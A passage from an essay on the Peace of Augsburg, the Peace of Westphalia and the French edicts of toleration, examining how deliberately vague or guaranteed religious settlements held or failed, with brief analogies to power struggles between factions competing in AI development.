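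The declaration was legally weak because the main treaty invalidated any declaration contrary to it. Ferdinand tried to fix this by adding that the Catholic clergy had agreed, as a favour to him, not to apply that provision in this case. But he did not publish the declaration with the peace, and it remained practically unknown for almost two decades. Officials in the chancery of the elector of Saxony came across a copy in the spring of 1574, while an abbot was acting against his Protestant subjects and their defenders could find no good legal argument against him.

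Under §25, the estates promised to keep the peace until they restored religious unity by a council, talks or the Diet. If all of these failed, the agreement would remain in force as a "durable, permanent, unlimited, and eternal peace". Catholics and Lutherans could therefore both sign without settling whether the Lutherans would one day have to return to Rome.

### Where the text hid disagreement

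Ferdinand's two decisions each favoured one side. Brady reports that the Protestant estates never formally recognised the ecclesiastical reservation, and that the Catholics did not recognise Ferdinand's declaration, which they considered a gross violation of their own right of reformation. A Lutheran duke could make his Catholic subjects conform or leave, and the Catholics saw no reason why a Catholic bishop could not do the same to his Lutheran subjects. The Protestants could answer that a bishop, unlike a duke, could not change his religion and keep his land.

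Several other points were open to more than one reading.

| Question | Usual Protestant position | Usual Catholic position |
|---|---|---|
| Did a bishop who converted lose his lands? | No, because the Protestant estates had never consented to the rule. | Yes, because the rule was part of imperial law. |
| Did Ferdinand's declaration protect Lutherans under Catholic bishops? | Yes, because Ferdinand had full authority to issue it. | No, because it contradicted the main treaty. |
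| Could a Protestant ruler take over monasteries in his own land after 1552? | Yes, as part of the right of reformation. | No, and he had to return any that he had taken. |
| Could the government of a free city change the city's religion? | Yes, because cities were estates like the others. | No, because cities had to keep the worship they had in 1555. |
| Did the peace cover a Reformed prince? | Yes, according to Reformed princes, who claimed to accept the Augsburg Confession. Many Lutherans disagreed. | No. |

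The Reformed claim had some basis. Philip Melanchthon, who wrote the Augsburg Confession, later revised it in ways that some Calvinists could accept. Hesse-Kassel was already Reformed in practice when it adopted the Augsburg Confession in 1566, but it officially became Reformed only in 1605.

The historian Peter Wilson (2018) argues in *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague* that the wording on church lands was deliberately ambiguous, to reconcile the Lutherans to the peace. These lands made up about a seventh of the Empire, and noble families of both confessions had long relied on them to provide for younger sons and unmarried daughters. The lands also carried votes in the Diet, and Wilson thinks the Protestants were right to fear that they would lose any vote that split along religious lines if every bishopric remained Catholic permanently.

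Ambiguity made the peace easier to sign. A Lutheran who expected the ecclesiastical reservation to lapse and a Catholic who expected it to hold could each value the treaty more highly than if he had known whose reading would prevail. Optimism about winning a contest of ideas also makes a settlement easier to sign, but at Augsburg the two sides disagreed about what the law meant, and a court or an army would eventually have to decide the question.

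### How the peace broke down

The most serious test of the reservation came in Cologne, where Archbishop Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg converted to Calvinism, married, and in 1583 refused to resign. He gave Calvinism equal standing with Catholicism in his territory but did not try to convert his subjects by force. His marriage made Catholics suspect that he would turn the archbishopric into a hereditary principality.

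The archbishop of Cologne was also one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. The rulers of Saxony, Brandenburg and the Palatinate were already Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants four of the seven votes, a majority that could have elected a Protestant emperor.

The cathedral clergy elected a Catholic, Ernest of Bavaria, to replace Gebhard. Ernest's brother, the duke of Bavaria, and Philip II of Spain supported him, and Philip's army in the Netherlands recovered the territory. The Palatinate and the Dutch helped Gebhard, but most Lutheran princes stayed out. As a Calvinist, Gebhard had a weak claim to the protection of the peace even if the reservation was invalid. His defeat in 1588 upheld the reservation, but Catholic and foreign troops enforced it rather than a court that both sides trusted. A similar struggle over the bishopric of Strasbourg lasted until 1595.

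The institutions that should have settled such disputes were failing. Brady identifies the chief agencies for enforcing the peace as the Imperial Chamber Court and the Imperial Circles, which were regional bodies for policing, finance and defence. A commission from the Diet inspected the Chamber Court each year and heard appeals from its judgments. In 1588 the archbishop of Magdeburg was due to take part, but a Lutheran now governed that archbishopric, contrary to the reservation. The emperor, Rudolf II, cancelled the inspection rather than let him sit or openly turn him away. Appeals piled up, and a substitute committee broke down in 1601 over four monasteries that Protestant authorities had taken after 1552.

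More cases then went to the Aulic Council, a second high court at the emperor's residence. Protestants distrusted it because the emperor appointed its members. In 1607 it gave them their best-known grievance, over Donauwörth, a small free city with a Lutheran council and a Catholic minority centred on an abbey. In 1606 the monks had held a procession through the streets with banners flying, and a crowd attacked them. The law protected Catholic worship in the city as one of its two existing religions, but the city council did not accept that this protection extended to public processions.

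Rudolf outlawed Donauwörth and had Maximilian, the Catholic duke of Bavaria, enforce the ban. The city lay in a different Circle, whose Lutheran director would normally have had this task. Maximilian occupied the city in December 1607, kept it as security for his expenses and restored Catholic worship. The Catholics had a case, since a mob had broken the peace. To many Protestants, though, it looked as if a Catholic court had used a riot to hand a Protestant city to a Catholic prince.

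The Diet met at Regensburg a few weeks later. The Protestants asked it to confirm the Peace of Augsburg, but the Catholics would agree only if the Protestants returned the church property they had taken since 1552. The delegates of the Palatinate walked out, others followed, and the Diet ended in 1608 without a resolution. After another failed meeting in 1613, the Diet did not meet again for many years.

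In May 1608 several Protestant princes, led by the elector of the Palatinate, formed the Protestant Union. Maximilian and a group of Catholic bishops formed the Catholic League in 1609. Both were officially defensive, and neither included everyone on its side. Saxony, the traditional leader of the German Lutherans, refused to join the Union. A disputed inheritance in Jülich-Cleves, on the lower Rhine, brought the Empire close to war between 1609 and 1614, but the parties avoided it.

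The war of 1618 began in Bohemia, where religious rights depended on promises by the king that were separate from the Peace of Augsburg. The Austrian Habsburgs had made concessions to their largely Protestant nobles in return for taxes to defend Hungary against the Ottomans. They made more during a family quarrel between 1608 and 1611, including the Letter of Majesty, a guarantee of religious freedom in Bohemia. Archduke Ferdinand, their chosen heir by 1617, began to reserve new posts for Catholics.

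On 23 May 1618, a group of Protestant nobles threw two Habsburg officials and a secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. All three survived. According to Wilson, the nobles knew they were a minority and wanted to force the moderates to choose a side. The rebels then offered the Bohemian crown to Frederick V, the Calvinist elector of the Palatinate, who accepted. After defeating the rebels in 1620, the Habsburgs confiscated their land and extended the war into Germany, where dispossessed nobles and foreign powers kept it going.

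The Augsburg clauses were still in dispute in 1629, when Emperor Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution. He claimed to be enforcing the peace of 1555 as Catholics understood it. The edict covered church property taken since 1552 and annulled the declaration that his grandfather, Ferdinand I, had signed. By the end of the Thirty Years' War, the Empire had lost about a fifth of its people.

### Whether the failure was built in

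Wilson points out that Germany had 63 years of peace after the settlement of 1555, its longest in modern history until 2008, while France had eight civil wars in the same period. Older historians often saw the settlement as a truce that delayed an inevitable war. Writing for Rorotoko, a site where authors introduce their books, Wilson says that tensions may have been easing by 1618, when the war began. The Catholic League had disbanded and the Protestant Union was close to collapse.

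In the abstract of *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48*, Wilson (2008) argues that the war broke out because tension in the Empire happened to coincide with a political and dynastic crisis in the Habsburg lands. This crisis made people doubt that the emperor could solve the Empire's old constitutional problems. Wilson also notes that the two sides did not divide neatly by religion, since most Lutheran princes tried to stay neutral in 1618 or supported the Catholic emperor. This suggests that Augsburg had done more than keep two hostile camps apart.

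The Empire avoided general war for 63 years after the treaty, but that figure overstates its internal peace, because the fighting over Cologne and Strasbourg took place inside the Empire and was about the treaty's terms. The peace also depended on some luck. If Gebhard had held Cologne, or if the Lutheran princes had gone to war for him, general war might have come after 28 years.

Brady is less impressed. He grants that the peace withstood the French and Dutch wars, the growth of Calvinism and the Catholic revival, but thinks later writers have exaggerated its importance as a symbol of religious goodwill. In his view it was only what it claimed to be, a temporary agreement until the religious division was settled, which never happened. The estates could not enforce it well enough to spare the Empire a second religious war, and the disputes over the reservation and the declaration remained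 unresolved throughout.

*The Thirty Years War* (Lind, Haude and colleagues, 2018), a discussion among five historians, shows how far opinion has moved. Sigrun Haude stresses that both sides worked hard to keep the peace, and that even the Union and the League took the treaty as their standard. Anuschka Tischer blames particular people, including Ferdinand and Frederick V, who insisted on their rights and were ready to fight for them. She also thinks the legal ambiguities and the rivalry with the Habsburgs could have produced a war sooner or later even if the Bohemian dispute had ended quietly. Gunner Lind says that in 1600 one could safely have predicted another big war, but not one so large and long.

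Christoph Kampmann's account of how the Thirty Years' War started offers the most useful comparison with a technological race. He finds that almost all the major parties tried to avoid war before 1618 and that none was ready for it. They fought because each feared that the enemy was only waiting for the right moment to attack. In private discussions, they repeatedly used the word *praevenire*, to forestall. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage in AI could lead to conflict in the same way.

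The two views can be reconciled, because Wilson is mainly explaining why war began and Brady why the peace could not prevent it. The treaty of 1555 did not cause the Bohemian revolt, but its unresolved clauses had helped to wreck the Diet and the courts, so the Empire had no forum that both sides trusted when the revolt came. Working institutions might not have stopped the rebels or Ferdinand, but they could have given other princes a way to contain the crisis.

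Deliberate vagueness may have been necessary to reach any agreement in 1555, so Ferdinand was not necessarily wrong to accept it. The Lutherans would probably have refused a treaty that plainly closed every bishopric to them, and the Catholics would probably have refused one that opened them all. The estates could have replaced the vague clauses later, while the peace still held, but each side preferred to wait for its own interpretation to prevail. It took thirty years of war before they agreed on a fixed date for determining who held church property and a way of deciding religious disputes without a majority vote.

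## Equal legal standing in the Peace of Westphalia

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War and settled most of the questions that the Peace of Augsburg had left open. It consists of two treaties dated 24 October 1648. The emperor and Sweden negotiated one at Osnabrück, and the emperor and France negotiated the other at Münster. The Osnabrück treaty contains the religious law. An earlier emperor had tried to settle the same questions by decree while he was winning the war.

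### The Edict of Restitution

By early 1629 the armies of Emperor Ferdinand II and the Catholic League had defeated the Bohemian rebels, the elector of the Palatinate and the king of Denmark. On 6 March Ferdinand issued the Edict of Restitution (translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Catholic Triumph*), which imposed the Catholic reading of the disputed Augsburg clauses about monasteries, bishoprics and the Lutheran subjects of Catholic rulers. He also ruled that Protestants who held bishoprics had no claim to the seats in the Diet that went with them.

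Ferdinand did not consult the Diet. He said the imperial archives proved that both sides had approved the ecclesiastical reservation, although its own text recorded their disagreement. He told the Imperial Chamber Court to judge by his reading, and he allowed no trial where a seizure was well known. His commissioners were to go from place to place and demand the property back, and anyone who refused would become an outlaw. Full enforcement would have returned more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and some 500 monasteries and other foundations to the Catholics.

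The edict frightened even people who had stayed out of the war or supported Ferdinand. Lutheran Saxony had helped him against the Bohemians and now stood to lose church lands. Catholic princes welcomed the return of monasteries but were uneasy about an emperor who could redistribute land by decree, and in 1630 the electors made him dismiss Wallenstein, his most successful general. Sweden invaded that summer. Austria-Forum's *Restitutionsedikt* attributes the Swedish king's decision to the conflict over the edict, which is too simple, because he also wanted to keep the emperor away from the Baltic coast. But the edict helped bring him German allies, including Saxony from 1631. Commissioners recovered some properties before the Swedish victories stopped them.

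In the settlement model, Ferdinand refused to compromise because his chance of winning (p) looked high. It was high partly because many Protestants had not fought. He gave them a reason to fight by announcing what he would do with victory, and this lowered p. A faction that was ahead in AI and began to impose its own order could make the same mistake, unless its lead was so large that no coalition could catch up.

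### Three years of bargaining

The emperor negotiated from a weak position. In March 1645 a Swedish army destroyed his forces at Jankau in Bohemia, and in August he had to invite all the imperial estates to the congress, giving up his sole right to negotiate for the Empire. Repgen, in *Negotiating the Peace of Westphalia*, counts 109 delegations representing 16 European states, 140 imperial estates and 38 other parties. Fighting continued throughout the congress because nobody managed to arrange an armistice.

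Religion was the hardest subject. Sweden opened in June 1645 by demanding that church matters return to their state in 1618, before the war. The Lutherans and then the Catholics presented long lists of grievances, and on some points their principles ruled out any compromise. The Lutherans regarded the peace of 1555 as a contract, which one party could not interpret for the other, while the Catholics regarded it as a law, which an emperor could claim to interpret, as Ferdinand had done in 1629. In May 1646 the two sides stopped talking directly and asked the emperor's chief envoy, Count Trauttmansdorff, to mediate. That November the Protestants still counted 53 unresolved differences of principle.

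Trauttmansdorff had a draft of the whole treaty ready by June 1647. In October the Catholic estates at Münster withdrew every concession he had made since the previous summer, but his side ignored them. The emperor's envoys, Sweden, the Protestants and the more powerful Catholic princes, who wanted to stop fighting, agreed on the final text in the spring of 1648 over the objections of weaker Catholics. Repgen observes that a majority of the estates thereby adopted a rule that religious questions would never again be decided by majority vote.

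### Equality between the confessions

Article V, in the translation from German History in Documents and Images, confirms the 1555 Peace of Augsburg, requires a "precise and mutual equality" between the estates of both religions, and forbids all force between them. The negotiators left open whether Augsburg was a contract or a law, but they declared that their own rulings on its disputed clauses were its permanent explanation, binding on every court, and that any later protest would have no legal effect. This removed the emperor's opportunity to issue another edict like that of 1629.

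The Peace of Westphalia (V §15) applied the ecclesiastical reservation equally to both sides in 1648, whereas at Augsburg it had bound only Catholic prelates. A Catholic bishop who became a Lutheran lost his office and income, as did a Lutheran bishop who became a Catholic. The clergy would then choose a successor of the bishop's former religion. The Protestants had rejected the reservation for ninety-three years, but accepted it once it also protected the bishoprics they already held.

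The Peace of Westphalia required Catholics and Lutherans to divide public offices equally in the free cities of Augsburg, Dinkelsbühl, Biberach and Ravensburg (V §3). Equality also came with limits on speech. Magistrates of both religions had to forbid anyone to attack the peace by preaching, teaching or writing (V §50), even those who thought it betrayed their church.

### The normative year

The negotiators of 1648 chose 1624 as a reference year to settle who kept the church property taken since 1552 and to stop converted rulers from converting their lands. Whoever held a bishopric, monastery or church income on 1 January 1624 would keep it (V §§2, 14, 25 and 26), and people who had worshipped in their own way at any time during 1624 could go on doing so (V §31). This distribution was to last until the confessions reunited, or forever if they never did.

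Each possible date favoured some parties over others. The 1618 date that Sweden wanted would have undone all the Catholic gains of the war. The Peace of Prague, which the emperor made with Saxony in 1635, used a date in 1627, when Catholic armies had already advanced into northern Germany. By the start of 1624 the Catholics had won in Bohemia and the Palatinate, but most northern bishoprics were still in Protestant hands.

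A court could apply a date without deciding which side was right. It needed only documents and witnesses to establish who had said Mass in a given church in a given year. Neither side could defend the rule by its own principles, but both accepted it as a necessity. Repgen points out that no Protestant theology could justify using a date to determine which confession prevailed in a place, and that the transfer of so much church land to Protestant princes was totally contrary to Catholic canon law.

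The results were sometimes odd. Schindling mentions in *Neighbours of a Different Faith* that four Catholic posts survived among the cathedral clergy of the Protestant prince-bishopric of Lübeck because Catholics had held them in 1624. In Osnabrück itself, Catholic bishops were to alternate with Protestant princes of the house of Brunswick-Lüneburg. The rule also protected legal positions rather than majorities. Within a few decades, immigration gave the Lutheran city of Regensburg a mostly Catholic population, but its citizen body remained Protestant until the Empire ended.

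### A Catholic elector in Lutheran Saxony

In 1697 Augustus the Strong, elector of Saxony, became a Catholic so that he could be elected king of Poland. The Augsburg rule would have let him tell his subjects to convert or leave, but under the Peace of Westphalia they kept the religion their territory had in 1624, and Catholic worship at Dresden stayed within the court. The Saxon envoy still chaired the weekly meetings of the Protestant estates at the Diet, according to the University of Mainz (2018), although Hanover and Brandenburg had more influence there.

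The case of Augustus does not prove that the rule restrained him. He wanted a crown and needed taxes from Lutheran nobles and towns, and there is little sign that he cared what Saxon villagers believed. Rulers had left their subjects' religion alone before any rule obliged them to. In 1615, for example, the Calvinist elector of Brandenburg confirmed the Lutheran religion of his territory by a treaty with its estates.

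Several converts taken together provide better evidence. Schindling finds the same outcome, with Catholicism limited to the court, in Hanover and Schwerin in the seventeenth century and in Württemberg and Hesse-Kassel in the eighteenth. Some converts tested the limits of the treaty, including Landgrave Ernst of Hesse-Rheinfels, who helped re-establish Catholic communities. But apart from the Palatinate and its neighbour Pfalz-Zweibrücken, the religious map of 1648 changed only locally over the next century.

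The normative year also lowered the stakes of a ruler's conversion. Before 1648, a church that converted a prince could gain his whole country, so the other side had reason to fear every royal marriage and deathbed. Afterwards, it usually gained only a court chapel and some patronage. Each side therefore had less to gain from converting a ruler and less reason to go to war to prevent a rival from doing so.

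### Separate deliberation

Article V §52 addressed the Protestants' old fear of the Catholic majority in the Diet. When the Catholic and Protestant estates formed two parties, neither could outvote the other. The Diet would divide into two bodies, and the matter would remain open until they reached an "amicable agreement". Jurists called this *itio in partes*, or separate deliberation.

The rule covered religious matters "and all other affairs" in which the estates could not count as a single body, but it did not specify who would decide which affairs qualified. If a majority could decide, the rule would offer little protection. If either side could simply assert that an affair qualified, each would have a veto over nearly anything. The negotiators also failed to agree whether a majority could impose taxes, and left that question to the next Diet.

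A veto did not guarantee a decision, but it let the Protestants refuse a proposal and remain in the Diet, whereas in 1608 they had walked out. From 1663 the Diet sat permanently at Regensburg, and the Protestant envoys, who were better organised than the Catholics, used their weekly meetings to collect complaints.

A dispute in the small county of Nassau-Siegen shows how slowly religious complaints could move. Protestants there complained at Regensburg about their Catholic prince in February 1707 and again in September 1708. The Protestant body passed resolutions in 1708 and 1709 but did not write to the emperor until the end of December 1709, nearly three years after the first complaint. Patrick Milton's study of a later crisis, *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016), calls this conversion of religious quarrels into legal ones "juridification". It brought people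 in Nassau-Siegen little quick relief, but it gave princes a way to pursue grievances without raising troops.

### Calvinists and dissenting subjects

Article VII gave the Reformed the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans, which ended the dispute over whether the Peace of Augsburg covered them. Between Lutherans and Reformed, the reference date for religious rights was the date of the peace, 1648, instead of 1624. The Reformed landgraves of Hesse-Kassel therefore had to guarantee the Lutheran worship of their subjects around Marburg. A community could adopt its lord's religion at its own expense (VII §2), as long as it did not infringe on the rights of others.

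The Peace of Westphalia gave ordinary people more than the right to sell their property and leave, which they already had under the Peace of Augsburg. A subject's rights now depended on the religious practice in place in 1624.

| Subject's position | Rights under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Had public or private worship of his own confession during 1624 | Keeps that form of worship permanently (V §31) |
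| Had no such worship in 1624, or converted later, and his lord lets him stay | Prays at home, attends services in neighbouring places, and sends his children to schools of his own confession (V §34) |
| The same, but his lord orders him to leave | Sells his property or has relatives manage it, and may return to look after his affairs (V §36) |

A dissenter who stayed could also join a guild, inherit, use the hospitals and have an honourable burial (V §35). V §34 required lords to tolerate dissenters patiently, but V §36 still provided for people whose lord ordered them to emigrate. The introduction to the treaty in German History in Documents and Images therefore goes too far in stating that the treaty cancelled the ruler's right to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration. Lawyers could argue about how §34 and §36 fitted together, and this mattered a great deal in Salzburg.

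### Enforcement and the foreign guarantors

The Empire's own institutions had failed to enforce the Peace of Augsburg. Article XVII made the new treaty a permanent law of the Empire and added outside enforcement. All the parties had to defend every article against anyone, "without distinction of religion" (XVII §5). They included Sweden and, through the matching text signed at Münster, France. Steiger's *Concrete Peace and General Order* describes a procedure with two stages. The injured party first had to seek a friendly settlement or a court judgment. If the dispute was still unresolved after three years, all the other parties had to help the injured party, by force if necessary. No estate could use arms on its own to pursue a claim (XVII §7).

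The guarantors of the peace came from both confessions, and Catholic France had a strong interest in protecting German Protestants from the Habsburgs. Sweden received lands in northern Germany and a seat in the Diet, which gave it both a reason to care about the Empire's law and a duty to obey it. Steiger writes that the guarantee replaced an older practice in which the parties swore oaths and accepted the pope's power to hold them to those oaths or release them. Protestant rulers could not have relied on oaths that the pope could dissolve.

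Because the religious law was also part of an international treaty, the emperor and Diet could not change it on their own. The serious drawback was that the treaty also gave foreign powers a lawful reason to interfere in the Empire. The two guarantors used their position very differently.

In 1707 King Charles XII of Sweden, whose army was in Saxony, forced Emperor Joseph I to allow more Protestant churches in the neighbouring Habsburg province of Silesia under the Convention of Altranstädt. France had done the reverse ten years earlier. Louis XIV's troops had occupied much of the Palatinate during a war over the succession there, and the Treaty of Rijswijk, which ended the war in 1697, guaranteed public Catholic worship in the places they had occupied. This clause overrode the normative year, which France had promised to uphold. A guarantor strong enough to enforce a settlement can also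 break it, and factions that wanted a neutral power to police a no-lock-in settlement would face the same difficulty.

### Who was left out

Article VII ends by allowing no religion in the Empire beyond the three confessions. Anabaptists, among others, had no rights under it. Some rulers tolerated such groups anyway, usually for the sake of trade. At Altona, next to Hamburg, the count of Schaumburg-Pinneberg and later the king of Denmark tolerated Mennonites, an Anabaptist church.

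The normative year did not apply in most of the Habsburg lands, because the emperor refused to undo the Catholic restoration he had carried out there during the war. Bavaria obtained the same exemption for the Upper Palatinate through what Repgen calls a veiled clause. Saxony and Sweden won a few concessions in Silesia, including public Lutheran worship in Breslau and three new "peace churches" elsewhere. Protestants in the Austrian Alps and rural Bohemia kept their religion in secret for more than a century, with books sent from Regensburg, Nuremberg and Saxony. When Joseph II granted toleration in 1781, hundreds came forward to register.

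The papal envoy at Münster opposed the concessions throughout, and Pope Innocent X formally condemned them in 1650. The negotiators had expected this, and Article XVII §3 barred challenges to the treaty based on canon law, the edict of 1629, agreements with the popes or any other law. Catholic princes who had signed still felt exposed, and they employed scholars to write treatises explaining why they could sign in good conscience. A religious authority with no army could not undo the peace, but its refusal meant that devout Catholics could see the treaty only as something forced on them.

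### Sovereignty and religious freedom

Many people credit the Peace of Westphalia with creating the modern system of sovereign states. Theopolis Institute's *Myth of 1648* (2017) quotes international relations scholar Benno Teschke's summary of this view, in which rulers with sole control over armies and diplomacy replaced an older order under the Empire and the Church.

The treaty's text does not support such a large claim. Article VIII confirmed the estates' right to make alliances with foreign powers, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the treaty. According to Repgen, this followed existing custom and caused little controversy at the congress. He attributes its reputation as the treaty's main feature to nineteenth- and twentieth-century writers who judged the past by the standard of the powerful nation-state. Steiger stresses that the estates remained subject to the Empire's laws,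 courts and enforcement. In religion, the subject that had caused most of the trouble, a prince had less freedom after 1648 than before, because he could no longer change his territory's church and two foreign crowns could enforce the ban.

The popular view is partly right. Steiger thinks the congress confirmed Europe's shift, already well under way, towards legally independent powers with no pope or emperor above them. Catholic, Lutheran and Reformed rulers made a treaty on equal terms, and the same powers based later peace treaties on it. But Steiger denies that modern international law began at Westphalia.

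The treaty did not establish religious freedom, though eighteenth-century supporters of toleration liked to think it had. Repgen argues that its drafters thought of churches rather than individuals. A Lutheran's right to a church building depended on where he lived and on what had happened there in 1624. The clause on private devotion mentions liberty of conscience and made a real difference to dissenters living under a tolerant lord, but it covered only members of the recognised confessions.

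### The Palatinate crisis of 1719

The Palatinate had been the centre of German Calvinism. In 1685 a Catholic branch of its ruling family inherited it and began to favour Catholics, with some success. The Rijswijk clause gave Catholics further rights. Catholics and Reformed came to share many churches, with a wall between the choir and the nave. In 1705 the elector and Prussia agreed to divide the church buildings in a way that departed from the Peace of Westphalia.

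In 1719 Elector Charles Philip banned the Heidelberg Catechism, the main statement of Reformed belief, which condemned the Mass as idolatry. He also seized the nave of the Church of the Holy Spirit in Heidelberg, where the Reformed worshipped. The Reformed church council appealed to other Protestant rulers. King George I of Britain, who was also elector of Hanover, sent an envoy to Heidelberg in September, and the Protestant body at the Diet passed its first main resolution on 10 October. By late November Prussia had closed the Catholic church at Minden in retaliation, according to a British diplomat's report cited in Milton's article.

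That closure violated the treaty it was meant to enforce. Brandenburg-Prussia had received Minden in 1648 on condition that it preserve the rights of the Catholics there, who had done nothing to the Calvinists of Heidelberg. Article XVII §7 also barred estates from using force to pursue their own claims. But under the legal process, it could take three years before anyone had to help, and the Prussians wanted results sooner.

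It worked. Emperor Charles VI did not want a religious war in the Empire, so he pressed the elector, Charles Philip, to give way, and the Reformed got their nave back in 1720. Charles Philip moved his court to Mannheim. Disputes over other churches continued for years.

Fear of war clearly moved the emperor and the elector, but the rules also mattered because they defined what each side could demand. The Protestants asked for a return to the position that the law protected. The elector could grant this without conceding anything about religion, and once he did, Prussia could reopen a Catholic church. In 1607, the occupation of Donauwörth had led within months to the collapse of the Diet and two armed alliances. In 1719 the Diet kept meeting, and the smaller estates used its Protestant body to hold Prussia to a common policy. The body even persuaded Prussia to join in declaring void an agreement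 that Prussia itself had made in 1705.

### The Salzburg expulsion

The second major test came in Salzburg, an Alpine principality ruled by a Catholic archbishop, where many farmers and miners were secretly Lutheran. In October 1731 Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian ordered them to leave. About 20,000 went, most of them in 1732, and the majority settled in East Prussia, where King Frederick William I wanted to repopulate land that plague had emptied.

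Schindling concludes that the law was on Archbishop Firmian's side, because these Protestants could not show that they had worshipped publicly in 1624. The law did allow the expulsion, but not the way Firmian carried it out. The treaty allowed such emigrants at least three years to leave. Firmian gave people without property eight days, with winter approaching, and justified this by calling them rebels. After the Protestant estates protested about the deadlines, he extended them for landowners.

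No war followed, in this case mainly because of the settlement's rules. Protestant princes had no legal ground for demanding that the Salzburgers be allowed to stay, so they argued about the terms of departure. Prussia also had reason to keep the peace, since it gained thousands of settlers and a reputation as protector of the Protestant faith. But the Salzburgers lost their homes under a settlement that was working. Its first purpose was to protect rulers from each other, and subjects had only the protection that their ancestors' worship in 1624 entitled them to.

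### The veto in use

The Diet formally divided into its two bodies only a handful of times before the Empire ended in 1806. The Protestants usually got what they wanted by threatening a division or by sending joint letters to the emperor. The rule's effect is hard to measure because the threat of a veto could influence decisions without a formal division.

Its most famous use had little to do with religion. In 1756 King Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony, beginning the Seven Years' War, and Emperor Francis I wanted the Diet to outlaw him. On 29 November 1758 the Protestant body passed a resolution, printed as *Conclusum Corporis Evangelicorum*, defending the article of the emperor's election promises that restricted his power to outlaw an estate. Frederick's supporters used the body and the threat of separate deliberation to block the ban, which the emperor never imposed.

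Here the rule protected Frederick, a Protestant king, from punishment for attacking a Lutheran country. The vague words "all other affairs" had allowed a safeguard for worship to be used to protect a great power. Frederick's army of 150,000 soldiers protected him more than the procedure did, since he would have gone on fighting even if he had been outlawed. Repgen dates the weakening of the Empire as a peaceful legal association to Frederick's reign.

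The religious clauses lasted longer. Westphal, in *Der Westfälische Frieden 1648*, credits the settlement with securing peace within the Empire until 1806. She has a good case if this means religious peace, but a broader claim is hard to reconcile with Prussia's wars against Austria from 1740 onwards. The two fought over Silesia and leadership in Germany. Each at times presented itself as the defender of its faith, but neither went to war to change what people in the other's territories believed.

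## How long religious settlements lasted and what ended them

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that the agreements held. The German evidence is mixed. The Peace of Augsburg kept general war out of the Empire for 63 years, and the religious clauses of Westphalia lasted until 1806. Some religious settlements in France, Switzerland, Poland and Austria failed within months, and others lasted for generations.

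### The French edicts before 1598

French kings tried to settle the conflict through edicts, laws they issued on their own authority. In January 1562 Catherine de' Medici, governing for her eleven-year-old son Charles IX, issued the Edict of Saint-Germain, which let Protestants worship in public outside towns. *Reports on historical peace treaties and agreements* (Jürgens, Pasture and colleagues, 2022) attributes its failure to opposition from the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's highest court. Because of this opposition, many Catholics still considered Protestant services a crime, while Protestants believed they were legal. On 1 March the duke of Guise came across Protestants worshipping in a barn at Wassy, and his men killed dozens of them. The first of eight civil wars began within weeks.

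Each of the first seven wars ended with a new edict.

| Edict | Main terms for the Huguenots | Time until the next war |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Germain, January 1562 | Public worship outside towns | Six weeks |
| Amboise, March 1563 | Worship on some nobles' estates, where it already took place, and in one town per district | Four and a half years |
| Longjumeau, March 1568 | Return to the terms of Amboise | About five months |
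| Saint-Germain, August 1570 | Four fortified towns for two years | Two years |
| Boulogne, July 1573 | Public worship in three towns | About seven months |
| Beaulieu, May 1576 | Worship almost everywhere outside Paris, and eight fortified towns | About seven months |
| Poitiers, September 1577 | Narrower rights of worship, and about fifteen fortified towns | Two years |
| Fleix, November 1580 | Confirmation of Poitiers | Just over four years |

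Garrisson (1998), in *L'Edit de Nantes*, counts seven pacification edicts before the Edict of Nantes, all short-lived. Her count presumably leaves out the first edict, which was issued before the fighting began.

The settlements failed partly because their terms reflected the latest campaign, so whichever side disliked them could hope for better ones after another war. The Huguenots were weak after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, and the Edict of Boulogne allowed them public worship only in La Rochelle, Nîmes and Montauban. Three years later a Protestant army, with German troops and discontented Catholic nobles, threatened Paris, and the king conceded far more in the Edict of Beaulieu. Catholics formed leagues against that edict, and he abandoned it before the end of the year.

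### The Edict of Nantes and its garrisons

Henry IV had led the Huguenots before he became a Catholic in 1593 to secure his throne. His Edict of Nantes (1598) allowed Protestant worship in specified places, but not in Paris, and gave Protestants access to public office. It also required them to close their shops on Catholic feast days.

*The Edict of Nantes (1598)*, a page from the Musée protestant, an online museum of French Protestantism, describes four documents. The edict itself had 92 articles and was "permanent and irrevocable". A second document had 56 articles, mainly on local matters. The other two were royal warrants. One provided money for Protestant ministers, and the other let the Huguenots keep 150 places of refuge for eight years, including 51 strongholds with Protestant garrisons. According to the French study *Une solution armée de coexistence*, these included every place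 they had held in the summer of 1597. The king kept the second warrant secret and did not have the Parlement register it, so it was a personal promise.

The garrisons addressed a commitment problem. The king commanded far more soldiers than the Huguenots and might break his word once the country was calm, but the 51 Huguenot strongholds would make that harder. *Pacifying the Kingdom of France at the Beginning of the Wars of Religion* describes mixed courts and commissions where both sides could take smaller disputes.

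The same garrisons gave the crown a reason to attack. Musée protestant's *Protestant Strongholds* explains that the crown came to see them as a "State within the State" as the danger of civil war receded. Henry renewed the warrant in 1606, and his widow did so in 1611, after his assassination. Their son Louis XIII went to war with the Huguenots in 1621. La Rochelle, the strongest Huguenot town, surrendered in 1628 after a siege of about fourteen months in which most of its people starved. Under the Peace of Alès (1629), the Huguenots lost their strongholds but kept their right to worship.

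French Protestants kept the Edict of Nantes for another 56 years with no army of their own. They stayed loyal during a mid-century revolt of nobles and judges, and in 1652 Louis XIV promised to maintain the edict in full. He withdrew the promise four years later, according to World History Encyclopedia. After 1661 his officials read the edict as narrowly as they could and demolished churches whose legal title was doubtful. From 1681 they billeted soldiers on Protestant families until the families converted.

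In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, on the grounds that most Huguenots had already become Catholics. Koyama and Johnson's *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark* notes that his ministers had exaggerated the number of converts. Perhaps 150,000 or more Huguenots fled abroad, although the king had forbidden them to leave.

The loss of the garrisons made the revocation possible but did not cause it. For two generations the Huguenots depended on the king's willingness to leave them alone, and when Louis XIV decided otherwise, they could not stop him.

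### The Swiss peace of 1531

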